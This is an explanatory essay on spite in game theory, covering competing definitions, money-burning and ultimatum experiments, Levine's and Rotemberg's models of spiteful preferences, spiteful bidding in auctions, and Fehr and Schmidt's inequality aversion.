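# Spite in game theory: paying to harm others without gain

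## What counts as spite

In game theory, spite is behaviour that lowers another player's payoff without material gain to the actor, and it usually lowers the actor's own payoff too. Economists, psychologists and biologists all study spite, but they do not all define it the same way. A simple example illustrates most of their disagreements. Two strangers have 10 each, and the first may pay 1 to destroy 5 of the second's money. Nobody receives the 5. The second stranger has done nothing to the first, and they will not meet again. If the first stranger pays, they end up with 9 and 5 instead of 10 each.

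Whether paying to harm someone is a mistake depends on the difference between payoff and utility. A payoff is the money or other material result that a player receives. Utility is a number that represents how much the player values the whole outcome, which can include other people's payoffs. Someone who prefers 9 for themselves and 5 for the other player to 10 each gains utility by giving up payoff. Game theory allows such a preference, which economists usually write as a negative weight on the other player's payoff. The familiar prediction that nobody would pay requires the extra assumption that people care only about what they themselves receive.

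The price of harm is the actor's cost divided by the victim's loss, which here is 1/5, or 0.2.

### The choice as a game

Now suppose both strangers have this option and must choose at the same time. In each cell, the first number is the first player's payoff and the second is the second player's.

| | Second player leaves the money alone | Second player pays to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| **First player leaves the money alone** | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
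| **First player pays to destroy** | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other player does. For someone who cares only about their own payoff, leaving the other player's money alone is dominant, because they get 10 rather than 9 if the other player does the same, and 5 rather than 4 if the other player destroys their money. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. When both players care only about their own payoffs, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which neither destroys anything.

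Different preferences lead to different equilibria. Destroying is the dominant strategy for a player who enjoys the other's loss of 5 more than they mind losing 1. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, also describe players who prefer to destroy only if their partner does. These players have no dominant strategy. When two of them meet, there is one equilibrium where both destroy and another where neither does. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. So an observer who sees a player pay 1 to destroy 5 can't tell from that alone whether the player enjoys harming others or expected the other player to destroy too.

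All of this assumes one-shot play, in which the players meet only once. In repeated play, someone who is harmed may later retaliate, or may treat the player who harmed them better. A player may therefore destroy or hold back for reasons unrelated to how much they enjoy the other's loss.

### Four kinds of act

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social acts by whether the actor and the recipient each gain or lose. He named two of the four combinations, selfishness and altruism, and added a third, spite, in 1970. In *Social semantics* (2007), West, Griffin and Gardner proposed calling the fourth "mutual benefit", because biologists already used "cooperation" and "mutualism" for other things.

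| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Paying 1 to destroy 5 belongs in the bottom right corner. If the first stranger could keep the 5 instead of destroying it, the victim would lose just as much, but the act would be selfish. The victim's loss is therefore never enough to identify spite without also knowing whether the actor gained or lost.

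The table has no row for an actor who neither gains nor loses. Suppose the actor could destroy the 5 without losing anything. West and colleagues define spite as behaviour that leaves both sides worse off, which would exclude this case, whereas Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, gives a version of the table in which a spiteful actor may lose something or nothing. Psychologists also differ on this point. McCarthy-Jones, in *On Spite*, an extract from a 2021 book, credits the psychologist David Marcus with a "strong" definition, which requires that the actor suffer harm too. In weaker definitions, the actor only risks harm or gains nothing. Marcus requires harm to the actor because it helps to separate spite from other hostile or sadistic behaviour.

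Experimenters disagree about whether harm counts as spite when the person doing it gives up nothing. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, object that this departs from the standard definition. In their one-shot game, a player gives up one point for every three taken from a partner. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, do call such harm spite. They gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others without losing anything themselves, in a way the victims could not detect.

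Staněk and colleagues had a decent reason for making harm free: a person with only a faint wish to hurt others would not pay to do it, so an experiment that charged for harm would miss that person. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that a purely selfish player then has no reason to choose either way. My payoff is the same whether or not I destroy your money, so every combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium among selfish players, and someone might destroy out of boredom. Harm that the actor pays for is therefore stronger evidence of spite. It is probably best to call both kinds of harm spite and to say each time whether the actor paid.

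### Payoffs, motives and fitness

Most uses of the word come down to one of three definitions.

An act is spite under the payoff definition if both the person who does it and the person it targets lose. McCarthy-Jones retells a folktale in which a man may have one wish, on condition that his hated neighbour gets double, and the man wishes to be blind in one eye. The definition is easy to apply in a laboratory, where an experimenter can count the money without guessing what anyone is thinking. It is harder to apply elsewhere, because somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. McCarthy-Jones asks whether a suicide bomber who expects a reward in the next life, and compensation for the family in this one, has harmed themselves at all. Somebody also has to decide over what period to count gains and losses, since an act that costs money this week may bring in more next year.

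An act is spiteful in motive if the actor seeks the harm as an end in itself. Watson and colleagues use this test to separate spite from punishment, in which the harm is a means of changing what the target does later. They give two examples from animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, while capuchin monkeys removed a partner's access when the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues read the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. The second reading seems too quick to me, because the capuchins may have been showing envy, a dislike of having less, and might have lost interest once the shares were equal.

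[Correction: the last sentence above contains a garbled phrase. It should begin "The second reading seems too quick, since an animal that reacts to a partner's larger share may be showing envy".]

Motives are also hard to tell apart. Staněk and colleagues call people "spiteful" whether they want to harm a partner or to finish ahead of one, and acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the two motives. Strictly, only the first group seeks harm as an end, while the second uses it to gain a higher rank.

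Biologists call an act spite if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both actor and recipient, where fitness is roughly the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. West and colleagues add that the effect must be absolute, so doing better than one's immediate neighbours is not in itself a gain, though it becomes one if it leaves room for more of the actor's young. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, apply this to animals that hold larger territories than they need. Earlier writers had called this behaviour spiteful because holding the extra land lowers the owner's fertility and shuts others out. Patel and colleagues show that it also reduces the competition for space that the owner's offspring face, and that the behaviour is selfish once this benefit is counted. True spite is rare and needs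 special conditions, which biologists state with Hamilton's rule.

The three definitions can disagree about a single act. Suppose the first stranger pays 1 to destroy 5 out of pure malice, and bystanders who notice spend years avoiding this person and leaving them the best grazing land. Both strangers lost money at first, and the actor wanted to do harm, so the act is spite by payoffs and by motive. If the grazing land means more surviving children, a biologist would call the act selfish. McCarthy-Jones describes such spite as "maturing into selfishness". An act can also be spite to a biologist but not by motive, since biologists look for spite in bacteria and wasps without supposing that either wishes anyone ill.

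Writers on fair division, the study of how to split goods such as a cake among several people, use the word in another sense. They call a player spiteful if the player values an allocation less when others gain from it. This describes the player's preferences, so a player can be spiteful without giving up or destroying anything. This sense is closer to envy, because the player dislikes other people's good fortune. Unlike envy, though, the dislike can persist when the player has as much as the others or more.

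### Three games

Experimenters mostly study these questions with three games.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the money is split as proposed; otherwise, both players get nothing. A responder who cares only about their own payoff accepts any offer above zero.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, introduced the money-burning game. Four players first bet for ten rounds. The experimenters openly favour two of them, who get 130 units of experimental money per round while the others get 100, and who later receive a gift of 500. Each player may then pay to eliminate part of anyone else's money, at a price of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 per unit eliminated, depending on the session. The decision is anonymous and final. By then the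 favoured players hold about £11 on average and the others about £6, so a player who burns someone else's money may be trying to even things out.

To exclude that reason, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed a joy-of-destruction game in which two players have endowments that are equal in expectation. Each player earns money by rating magazine advertisements, and then both simultaneously decide how much of the other's money to destroy, at no cost to themselves. The same pairs play for several rounds. In an open version, the victim can see what the partner did, while in a hidden version, random losses help conceal it. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, reduced the game to a single round with identical endowments and made destruction costly. According to a review of these experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026), *The Dark Side of Human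 Decision-Making*, the ratio of cost to damage was 1 to 5, the same as in the strangers' choice.

Researchers use the names of these games inconsistently. Staněk and colleagues treat "money-burning game" and "joy-of-destruction game" as two names for the same game, while Jeon and Mago distinguish them because unequal earnings give players a grievance that equal endowments do not. Checking how much each player started with is therefore safer than relying on the name.

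### Five awkward cases

During a strike, the employer loses output and the workers lose wages, so judged by payoffs it looks like spite. But a worker who gives up four weeks' pay and wins a 10 per cent rise has made the money back after forty weeks, and from then on the strike was selfish in Hamilton's sense. If the strike fails, both sides have lost. In either case the workers want higher pay and would happily take it without a strike, so judged by motive even a disastrous strike is not spite.

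In a price war, a firm sells below cost, losing money to make its rival lose money too. If it hopes to raise prices after the rival has gone, its losses are an investment. Although firms have no offspring, this resembles the reasoning of Patel and colleagues about territories, where harming others benefits the actor by weakening competition. An owner who keeps cutting prices just to see a rival ruined, with no prospect of recovering the losses, is acting out of spite.

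Carrying out a threat may be deterrence rather than spite. Suppose the first stranger says, "Give me 2 or I will pay 1 to destroy 5 of yours," and the second refuses. Carrying out the threat leaves the first stranger with 9 instead of 10, but the loss may be worth bearing if the two will meet again or other possible victims are watching, because the next demand will be more believable. Someone who harms only to deter would have no reason to do so if they could get the same compliance without it, while someone with a spiteful preference would still want to. In a one-shot game with no audience, deterrence can't explain the act, and the remaining explanations are anger, a wish to keep one's word, or a wish to hurt.

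Biologists define punishment as including a later benefit to the punisher. *Punishment*, a review, adopts a definition by Clutton-Brock and Parker in which a cheat lowers its partner's payoff, the partner accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then cooperates more. Both sides lose at first, as in spite, but the punisher gains overall from the cheat's later cooperation.

Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is harder to classify. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 loses 2 and costs the proposer 8, so the responder pays 0.25 per unit of harm. Both lose, so by payoffs this is spite. But the same rejection could come from anger at unfair treatment, dislike of ending up behind, or a wish to see the proposer get nothing. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* argues that an observer of the standard game cannot know whether a person who rejects wants to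 enforce fairness or is being spiteful and competitive. One rejection also doesn't show whether the behavior lowers the responder's fitness, since a habit of refusing bad offers might earn a person better ones over a lifetime.

Anonymous, costless destruction fails the strict payoff definition, which the rejected offer meets, because only the victim loses. It is still a better test for a spiteful motive, at least in a single round between equals, because the destroyer has no insult to respond to, no payoff gap to close and no future behaviour to influence. Abbink and Sadrieh concede, though, that a player may destroy because they expect their partner to do the same.

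## Spite as a weight on another player's payoff

A negative weight on another player's payoff leads directly to a rule for when someone will pay to do harm. With two players, the formula is:

utility = own payoff + w × other player's payoff

The weight w measures how much a player cares about one unit of the other player's payoff compared with one unit of their own. A player with a positive w is altruistic, a player with w = 0 is purely self-interested, and a player with a negative w is spiteful. For a spiteful player, the strength of spite is s = −w, which is positive. If s = 0.3, the player dislikes the other player gaining one unit as much as they dislike losing 0.3 units themselves.

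Suppose this player can pay c to make the other lose h. Paying lowers the player's utility by c and raises it by s × h, so the player pays if s × h is greater than c, or equivalently if

c/h < s

The left-hand side is the price of harm, and a spiteful player stops paying when it reaches s. In the strangers' choice, the first stranger pays if s is above 0.2.

This rule does not depend on what each player started with. Someone with s = 0.3 pays 1 to destroy 5 whether they are ahead, level or behind, and whether or not the victim has done anything to them. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's utility function, by contrast, people want to hurt only those who have more than they do. The rule also covers gains that a player turns down. A player with s = 0.3 gives up 1 to keep someone else from getting 4, because the price of 0.25 is below 0.3.

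Because the formula is linear, it also predicts all-or-nothing behaviour. If destroying the first unit is worth the price, so is destroying the last, and if harm is free, even the slightest spite leads a player to destroy everything. Some evidence supports this pattern. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* reports that Kimbrough and Reiss, who let people harm others at no cost, found that most participants were either as spiteful as possible or not spiteful at all, and that about 70 per cent were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were.

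### Spite in a stag hunt

Spite can also stop two people from doing something that would benefit them both. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and hunting smaller game alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Second hunter joins the stag hunt | Second hunter hunts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter joins the stag hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
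| **First hunter hunts alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

For self-interested players, the game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, both join the hunt, and a player who left would get 3 instead of 4. In the other, both hunt alone, and a player who switched to joining the hunt would get 0 instead of 3.

If both hunters have the same s and the first expects the second to join, joining gives the first hunter a utility of 4 − 4s. Hunting alone gives 3, because the abandoned partner gets nothing and the spite term is therefore zero. Joining is at least as good only if 4 − 4s ≥ 3, which means s ≤ 1/4. The price rule gives the same threshold, because a hunter who deserts gives up 1 and lowers the partner's payoff by 4, a price of 0.25.

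Once s exceeds 1/4, each hunter does better by hunting alone whatever the partner does, so both end up with 3 instead of 4. Both are worse off even when their spite is counted. With s = 0.3, each hunter's utility is 2.8 when they hunt together and 2.1 when they hunt apart, yet each would desert a partner who joined, because desertion gives 3. Spite has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. One spiteful hunter is enough to make both hunt alone if the other knows about the spite, because the other then expects to be deserted.

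With weaker spite, joint hunting is still an equilibrium, but much less doubt about the partner is enough to break it. A self-interested hunter joins if they think the partner is at least 75 per cent likely to join. A spiteful hunter requires a probability of at least 3/(4(1 − s)), which is 83 per cent when s = 0.1 and 94 per cent when s = 0.2.

### Levine's estimates

How spiteful are real people? Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, tried to find one distribution of weights that would explain behaviour in several different games. In Levine's model the weight depends on two things: how altruistic or spiteful the player is, and how altruistic or spiteful the player believes the opponent to be. Writing t₁ for the player's own type and t₂ for the opponent's believed type, the weight on the opponent's payoff is

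w = (t₁ + λt₂) / (1 + λ)

A player's type is a number between −1 and 1, and it is negative for spiteful people. λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the opponent's type matters. If λ = 0, a player treats everyone alike, as in the simple formula. If λ is positive, even a fairly mild person may want to hurt someone who seems spiteful.

Levine fitted this model to ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues had run in four countries, using only the last of ten rounds so that players had had time to learn. He scaled the 130 offers as if each game had divided $10, then grouped them into three levels.

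| Proposer tries to keep | Share of proposers | Responders who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 20% | 65% |

Levine assumed three types of people, one for each row, with the most spiteful asking for $7. The same types play both roles, which rules out a fixed weight. When a proposer asked for $7, 35 per cent of responders refused, but only 20 per cent were of the most spiteful type. Some of the middle group must therefore have refused while others accepted, so that group must have been close to indifferent. Refusing means giving up $3 to cost the proposer $7, which leaves a person indifferent if w = −3/7, or about −0.43. But a proposer with that weight would get an expected utility of 3.71 from asking for $7 and only 3.43 from asking for $6. The middle group should therefore have asked for $7, but it asked for $6.

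A positive λ removes the contradiction. In the model, only the most spiteful people ask for $7, so a responder from the middle group can infer that the proposer is one of them and becomes more hostile than towards a stranger. With λ = 0.45, Levine's preferred value, the middle group's weight on the other player's payoff is about −0.22 against an average opponent and −0.43 against someone who has asked for $7.

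The table below gives Levine's estimates. The last column applies the formula to a stranger of average type, which is −0.21.

| Type | Share of people | Own type, t | Weight on an average stranger's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.90 | −0.69 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Altruistic | 28% | +0.29 | +0.13 |

Levine's "normal" type is slightly spiteful, with a weight of −0.22 on another player's payoff. A person of this type would pay 1 to destroy 5 of a stranger's payoff, because the price of 0.2 per unit destroyed is just below 0.22. The spiteful type would also pay, and together the two types make up 72 per cent of people. At a price of 0.25, only the spiteful type, 20 per cent of people, would pay.

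These estimates are imprecise. The ultimatum data are consistent with any λ from about 0.22 to 0.58 and with a normal type anywhere from −0.30 to −0.10, and Levine describes his choice of values within those ranges as somewhat arbitrary. The data also provide almost no information about how altruistic the altruists are. With the same types, the model also has equilibria in which every proposer asks for $7 or every proposer asks for $8.

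Levine had chosen the parameters to fit the ultimatum game, so a good fit there was weak evidence for the model. A centipede game run by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey was a better test. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to grab a pot of money or pass. The one who grabs gets 80 per cent and the other gets 20 per cent, and each pass doubles the pot. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, the first should grab at once, but only about 8 per cent did.

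Levine used the last move to work out the altruists' weight on the other player's payoff. A player who reaches it can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other gets $6.40. Passing costs the player $1.60 and gives the other $5.60 more, so a player who is indifferent between the two has a weight of 2/7, or about 0.29. In the experiment, 18 per cent of the players who reached the last move passed. This was fewer than the 28 per cent whom Levine had classed as altruists, so Levine took the altruists to be indifferent.

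That left no free parameters for the earlier moves, and the model predicted them well. Levine measured its errors by the utility players lost when they didn't make the choice that was best for them under the model. The average loss was about 1.5 cents per player per game, compared with 14.5 cents for a model of purely selfish players.

The estimates did less well with public goods games, in which players can give tokens to a common pool. Levine examined an experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker. In two of its four versions, contributions came to 29 and 24 per cent of the maximum, close to the 28 per cent predicted with three types of player. In a third version nobody contributed, again as predicted. But most people who gave anything gave only some of their tokens, whereas a linear utility function implies that they would give all or none. The model also can't explain why people give money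 away in dictator games, where one player decides how much to hand to another, because nobody whose weight on the other player's payoff is below 1 would give up a dollar for someone else to get it.

In a market experiment by Roth and colleagues, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them, and the price soon rose to $9.95 or $10. This is the price expected if everyone is selfish, but altruistic and spiteful buyers would bid the same way, because a single buyer can make the others as a group poorer only by winning. If a buyer drops out, the sale still goes ahead, and the $10 of value goes to the seller and some other buyer.

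The evidence hardest to reconcile with Levine's model comes from a public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which players could be spiteful as well as generous. Levine reports that very few were spiteful. The game had four players and a single round, so nobody could respond to earlier bad treatment. Levine accepts that the result counts in favour of retaliation as a separate motive, one that depends on what the other person did and not only on what kind of person they seem to be. His model predicts that if players could take money from another player at a modest cost, at least 20 per cent would do it even with no earlier move to react to.

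### Rotemberg's objection

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, thinks Levine's estimates greatly overstate spite. By Rotemberg's calculation, they imply that 72 per cent of people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20 per cent would pay more than 95 cents. Because police can't prevent every act of vandalism, we would expect a population this spiteful to commit a huge amount of it.

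Rotemberg's figures appear to be too high. Levine's formula gives 22 cents and 69 cents for an average stranger, and a limit of 90 cents even when one spiteful person faces another. Rotemberg seems to have left out the division by 1 + λ. The objection still holds with the corrected figures, because breaking a car window costs the vandal almost nothing and the owner a lot, so 72 per cent of people should be tempted to do it. But vandals also risk arrest and may feel guilty, and Levine meant the linear formula only for the small sums used in laboratories, which weakens the comparison.

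Rotemberg's laboratory evidence is harder to dismiss. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found that 73 per cent of their subjects would give up 100 units so that another person could gain 400. That requires a weight of at least 0.25, and even Levine's altruists have only 0.13 for an average stranger. Charness and Rabin also had people choose between taking 20 while the other player got 80 and leaving both with nothing. Levine's spiteful 20 per cent should have left both with nothing, but almost everyone took the 20. Rotemberg concedes that people may be generous in such experiments because they fear being found out, but that fear would have to be strong to make Levine's spiteful type take the 20.

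In Rotemberg's own model, people are mildly altruistic until someone makes them angry. Each person normally puts a positive weight on other people's payoffs and expects a minimum level of altruism from them. They assume others meet this minimum until someone's behaviour shows otherwise. The weight on that person's payoff then drops suddenly to −1, and the angry person will pay up to a dollar to cost the offender a dollar. An angry responder in an ultimatum game therefore rejects any offer below half. Low offers are rejected more often because they reveal less altruism and so anger more people.

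The sudden drop lets Rotemberg's responders be harsh enough to match the data without any wish to hurt a stranger. Levine's weights change gradually with the opponent's type, so his formula produces enough rejections only if it includes people who are already fairly hostile before anything has happened.

But Rotemberg then has trouble explaining the proposers. In the data that Levine used, asking for $5 was always accepted. Asking for $6 earned $4.92 on average and asking for $7 earned $4.55, so the greedier proposers earned less on average. Levine can say that they were spiteful and accepted a lower average for the chance of leaving the other player with less. Rotemberg's proposers are not spiteful, so Rotemberg has to assume that they like risk. Without a taste for risk, the model predicts that more than half of responders would accept an offer of nothing, whereas Rotemberg cites estimates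 of 33 and 15 per cent. A moderate taste for risk fits the 33 per cent estimate, but the 15 per cent estimate requires a stronger one. Rotemberg admits that experiments on small gambles give mixed evidence on whether people like such risks.

Ultimatum rejections can't show which model is right, but the models' predictions differ sharply for unprovoked harm. If people can pay to destroy the money of a stranger who has done nothing to them, Levine's model predicts that a fifth or more will do so, while Rotemberg's predicts that hardly anyone will.

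### Spiteful bidding

A spiteful person can also do harm in an auction. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A self-interested bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Bidding more changes the result only when it makes them win at a price above their value.

A spiteful bidder has a reason to bid higher, because a losing bid can set the winner's price. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, give an example with two bidders who value an item at 5 and 10 and both have s = 0.1. If they bid their values, the second bidder wins, pays 5 and makes a profit of 5, which gives the first bidder a utility of −0.5. By bidding 8, the first bidder cuts the rival's profit to 2 and raises their own utility to −0.2.

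In this example the harm is free, since the first bidder knows that the rival will go to 10. Usually bidders don't know each other's values, and a high bid risks winning at a loss. To see how a spiteful bidder balances the two, suppose that there are two bidders, that each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each bidder has the utility

(1 − a) × own profit − a × rival's profit

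Vetsikas and Jennings (2007) use this version in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*. Their a ranges from 0 for a self-interested bidder to 1 for a bidder who cares only about hurting the rival. Dividing by 1 − a gives the earlier formula with s = a/(1 − a), so a = 0.2 corresponds to s = 0.25, the level of spite beyond which the stag hunt collapses.

We look for an equilibrium in which both bidders use the same rule B(v), where v is the bidder's value and higher values lead to higher bids. In such an equilibrium, neither bidder can gain by raising their bid by a tiny amount e.

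The spiteful bidder benefits when the rival has the higher value, which happens with probability 1 − v. The rival then wins and pays e more, which is worth ae to the spiteful bidder. The average benefit is therefore a(1 − v)e.

Raising the bid hurts the spiteful bidder when it turns a narrow defeat into a win. If B′(v) is the rate at which bids rise with value, the chance that the rival's bid lies in the small gap between the old and new bids is e/B′(v). The rival then has almost the same value v, and the price is almost B(v), so whoever wins loses B(v) − v. Winning lowers the spiteful bidder's utility by (1 − a)(B(v) − v) from taking on that loss and by a(B(v) − v) from missing the pleasure of seeing the rival suffer it, for a total of B(v) − v.

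Setting cost equal to benefit and cancelling e gives

(B(v) − v) / B′(v) = a(1 − v)

The solution is

B(v) = (v + a) / (1 + a)

This rule has a slope of 1/(1 + a) and exceeds the bidder's value by a(1 − v)/(1 + a). Dividing the excess by the slope gives a(1 − v), as required. In every other solution, bids grow without limit as v approaches 1. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) derives the same equilibrium with the weights written differently and proves that no bidder can gain by departing from it.

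With v = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the bid is 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. A bidder who values the item at 0 bids about 0.17, while a bidder who values it at 1 bids 1. Overbidding shrinks as the value rises because a bidder with a high value will probably win, and the winner's bid doesn't affect the price.

The item still goes to the person who values it most, but the seller collects more. With a = 0.2, the average price rises from 0.33 to 0.44, and the winner's average profit falls from 0.33 to 0.22. Sharma and Sandholm show that when one bidder is more spiteful than the other, the more spiteful one bids as if they were even more spiteful, while the less spiteful one holds back, and the item can go to the person who values it less.

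Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, were surprised to find that the equilibrium bid in a second-price auction does not depend on the number of bidders. This is because a small increase in a bid matters only if at most one rival has a higher value. Adding rivals changes the chance of pushing up a winner's price and the chance of winning by accident in the same proportion, so the balance between them does not change.

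Spite also raises bids in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. Unlike in a second-price auction, a losing bid doesn't affect what the rival pays, so a higher bid hurts the rival only by making them less likely to win. With two bidders the equilibrium bid is v/(2 − a), so a person with a value of 0.5 and a = 0.2 bids 0.28 instead of the self-interested 0.25. The seller's average revenue is 0.37, less than in the second-price auction. Brandt and colleagues show that the second-price auction brings in more unless bidders are all purely self-interested or all purely malicious, in which case the two auctions raise the same amount.

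### Other reasons to bid too much

In experiments, people bid above the level predicted for self-interested bidders in both kinds of auction. Morgan and colleagues argue that spite explains this better than the main alternative explanations do, but a high bid alone is poor evidence of spite.

People who dislike risk also bid high in first-price auctions, because a higher bid makes them more likely to win. Morgan and colleagues prove that a common form of risk aversion produces exactly the same bids as spite, whatever the number of bidders and however their values are distributed. Data from first-price auctions alone therefore could not separate the two. In a two-bidder experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, people bid about two-thirds of their value instead of half. Spite alone would explain this only if a were 0.5, meaning that bidders would pay up to a dollar to make their rival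 lose a dollar. Rotemberg's complaint about Levine applies even more strongly to that figure, so risk aversion probably explains at least some of the high bidding.

Risk aversion can't explain bids above value in a second-price auction, because bidding one's value is best for any self-interested person, however cautious. One possible explanation is that people overbid by mistake and seldom find out. Someone with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.58 against a rival who bids their true value overpays in only about 8 per cent of auctions, and never by more than 0.08. In an English auction, where the price rises in the open, bidders can see when it passes their value, and experimenters find much less overbidding.

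However, spite is also consistent with behavior in the English auction. While three or more bidders remain, someone who drops out does not set the final price, so only the last two have a spiteful reason to stay in past their values. Morgan and colleagues therefore predict that bidders will drop out at their values until two remain, and that those two will be willing to stay in past theirs. Bidders who learn from seeing the price, by contrast, should stop at their values throughout.

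Some people may bid more because they enjoy winning. That would raise every bid in a second-price auction by the same amount, whereas spite raises low bids most and leaves the highest unchanged. Regret is harder to separate from spite. Mill (2017), in *The spite motive in third price auctions*, shows that when the winner pays the third-highest bid, spiteful people bid the same as people who expect to regret their decision.

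Better tests change something that matters only to a spiteful person. Morgan and colleagues suggest replacing the human rivals with computers that bid in the same way, which should reduce spiteful overbidding but not affect risk aversion. Other tests tell bidders what the item is worth to their rivals. In *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions*, Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2007) predict that a spiteful bidder with the lower value will bid too much and the bidder with the higher value will bid too little, so that the spiteful one risks being left with the item. Kimbrough and Reiss, and separately David Cooper and Hanming Fang, found that people tend to overbid when they think the rival's value is much higher than their own, which makes it relatively safe to push up the price.

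*Spite vs. risk*, a working paper from the CESifo research network, compares spite and risk aversion as explanations for bidding in a second-price all-pay auction, in which the losers also pay. The two explanations predict different bids, and spite fitted the actual bids better. The bids also agreed with a separate measure of how spiteful the participants were, which is stronger evidence than a good fit alone because that measure did not come from the bids.

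Another problem outside the laboratory is that hurting a rival may be profitable. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G radio frequencies, in which the Cellcom group paid 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for a worse bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained that the other bidders had chosen to hurt the company. If they did, they may have done so for profit, since a competitor that has overpaid for its licences has less money to compete with later. The same weight *a* describes a bidder who enjoys a rival's loss and one who expects to earn more because of it, but only the first has a spiteful preference.

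## Spite, envy and dislike of inequality

Like the profit motive, a dislike of having less than others can look like a spiteful preference. Suppose the second stranger has 20 instead of 10, and the first, who still has 10, pays 1 to destroy 5 of the second's 20. The first stranger may enjoy the other's loss, or may just hate having less. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter has to see what the first stranger does when nobody else has more.

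### Fehr and Schmidt's utility function

The usual model of people who dislike inequality comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). If x is a player's own payoff and y is the other player's, the player's utility is

x − α(y − x) when the player is behind

x − β(x − y) when the player is ahead

and simply x when the two are level. So α (alpha) is the utility a player loses for each unit by which they are behind, and β (beta) is the utility they lose for each unit by which they are ahead. Pure envy is the case where α is positive and β is zero. Someone who is averse to inequality in both directions has a positive β as well.

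Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β. They cite a study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, whose subjects strongly disliked earning less than another person. Many also disliked earning more, though less strongly.

β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a player who is ahead does not care whether they keep a dollar or hand it to the other player. With β = 1, they would throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. α has no upper limit, and they think that some people have an α as high as 4.

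Rearranging the terms makes the function easier to compare with spite. A player who is behind has a utility of (1 + α)x − αy. Dividing this by 1 + α does not affect how the player ranks outcomes in which they are behind, and it gives

x − (α/(1 + α)) × y

This is the utility of a spiteful player with s = α/(1 + α). A player who is ahead has utility (1 − β)x + βy, which puts positive weight on the other player's payoff if β is above zero. An inequality-averse person therefore acts like a spiteful person when behind and like an altruist when ahead.

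### Behind, level and ahead

Suppose a player who is behind pays c to destroy h and is still behind afterwards. They lose c, and the gap shrinks by h − c, because they have become poorer too. Their utility changes by

−c + α(h − c)

This is positive when

c/h < α/(1 + α)

The right-hand side is always below 1, so a player will not pay 1 to destroy 1, no matter how envious they are, because that would leave the gap unchanged.

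If the player starts level or ahead and pays c to destroy a larger amount h, their lead grows by h − c. Their utility changes by −c − β(h − c), which is negative for any β that Fehr and Schmidt allow. Utility also falls if the player pays more than they destroy. A player who was level loses money and falls behind, and a player who was ahead loses more from the payment than they gain from the smaller lead.

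The table below gives the change in utility when a player pays 1 to destroy 5.

| Payoffs before (own, other's) | Payoffs after | Inequality-averse player | Spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | 9, 15 | 4α − 1 | 5s − 1 |
| 10, 10 | 9, 5 | −1 − 4β | 5s − 1 |
| 20, 10 | 19, 5 | −1 − 4β | 5s − 1 |

When the other player has 20 and the inequality-averse player has 10, the inequality-averse player pays if α is above 0.25, but when both have 10, no inequality-averse player pays. A spiteful player with s above 0.2 pays in all three rows.

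The price test also covers a player who ends up level with the other, as in the ultimatum game, where anyone with α above 1/3 will reject an offer of 2 out of 10. It does not cover a player who overtakes the other. If the strangers have 10 and 12, paying 1 to destroy 5 leaves them with 9 and 7. The first stranger was only 2 behind and is now 2 ahead, so they need an α above 0.5 to do this, even if they don't mind being ahead (β = 0). A test for envy therefore works best when the gap is wide.

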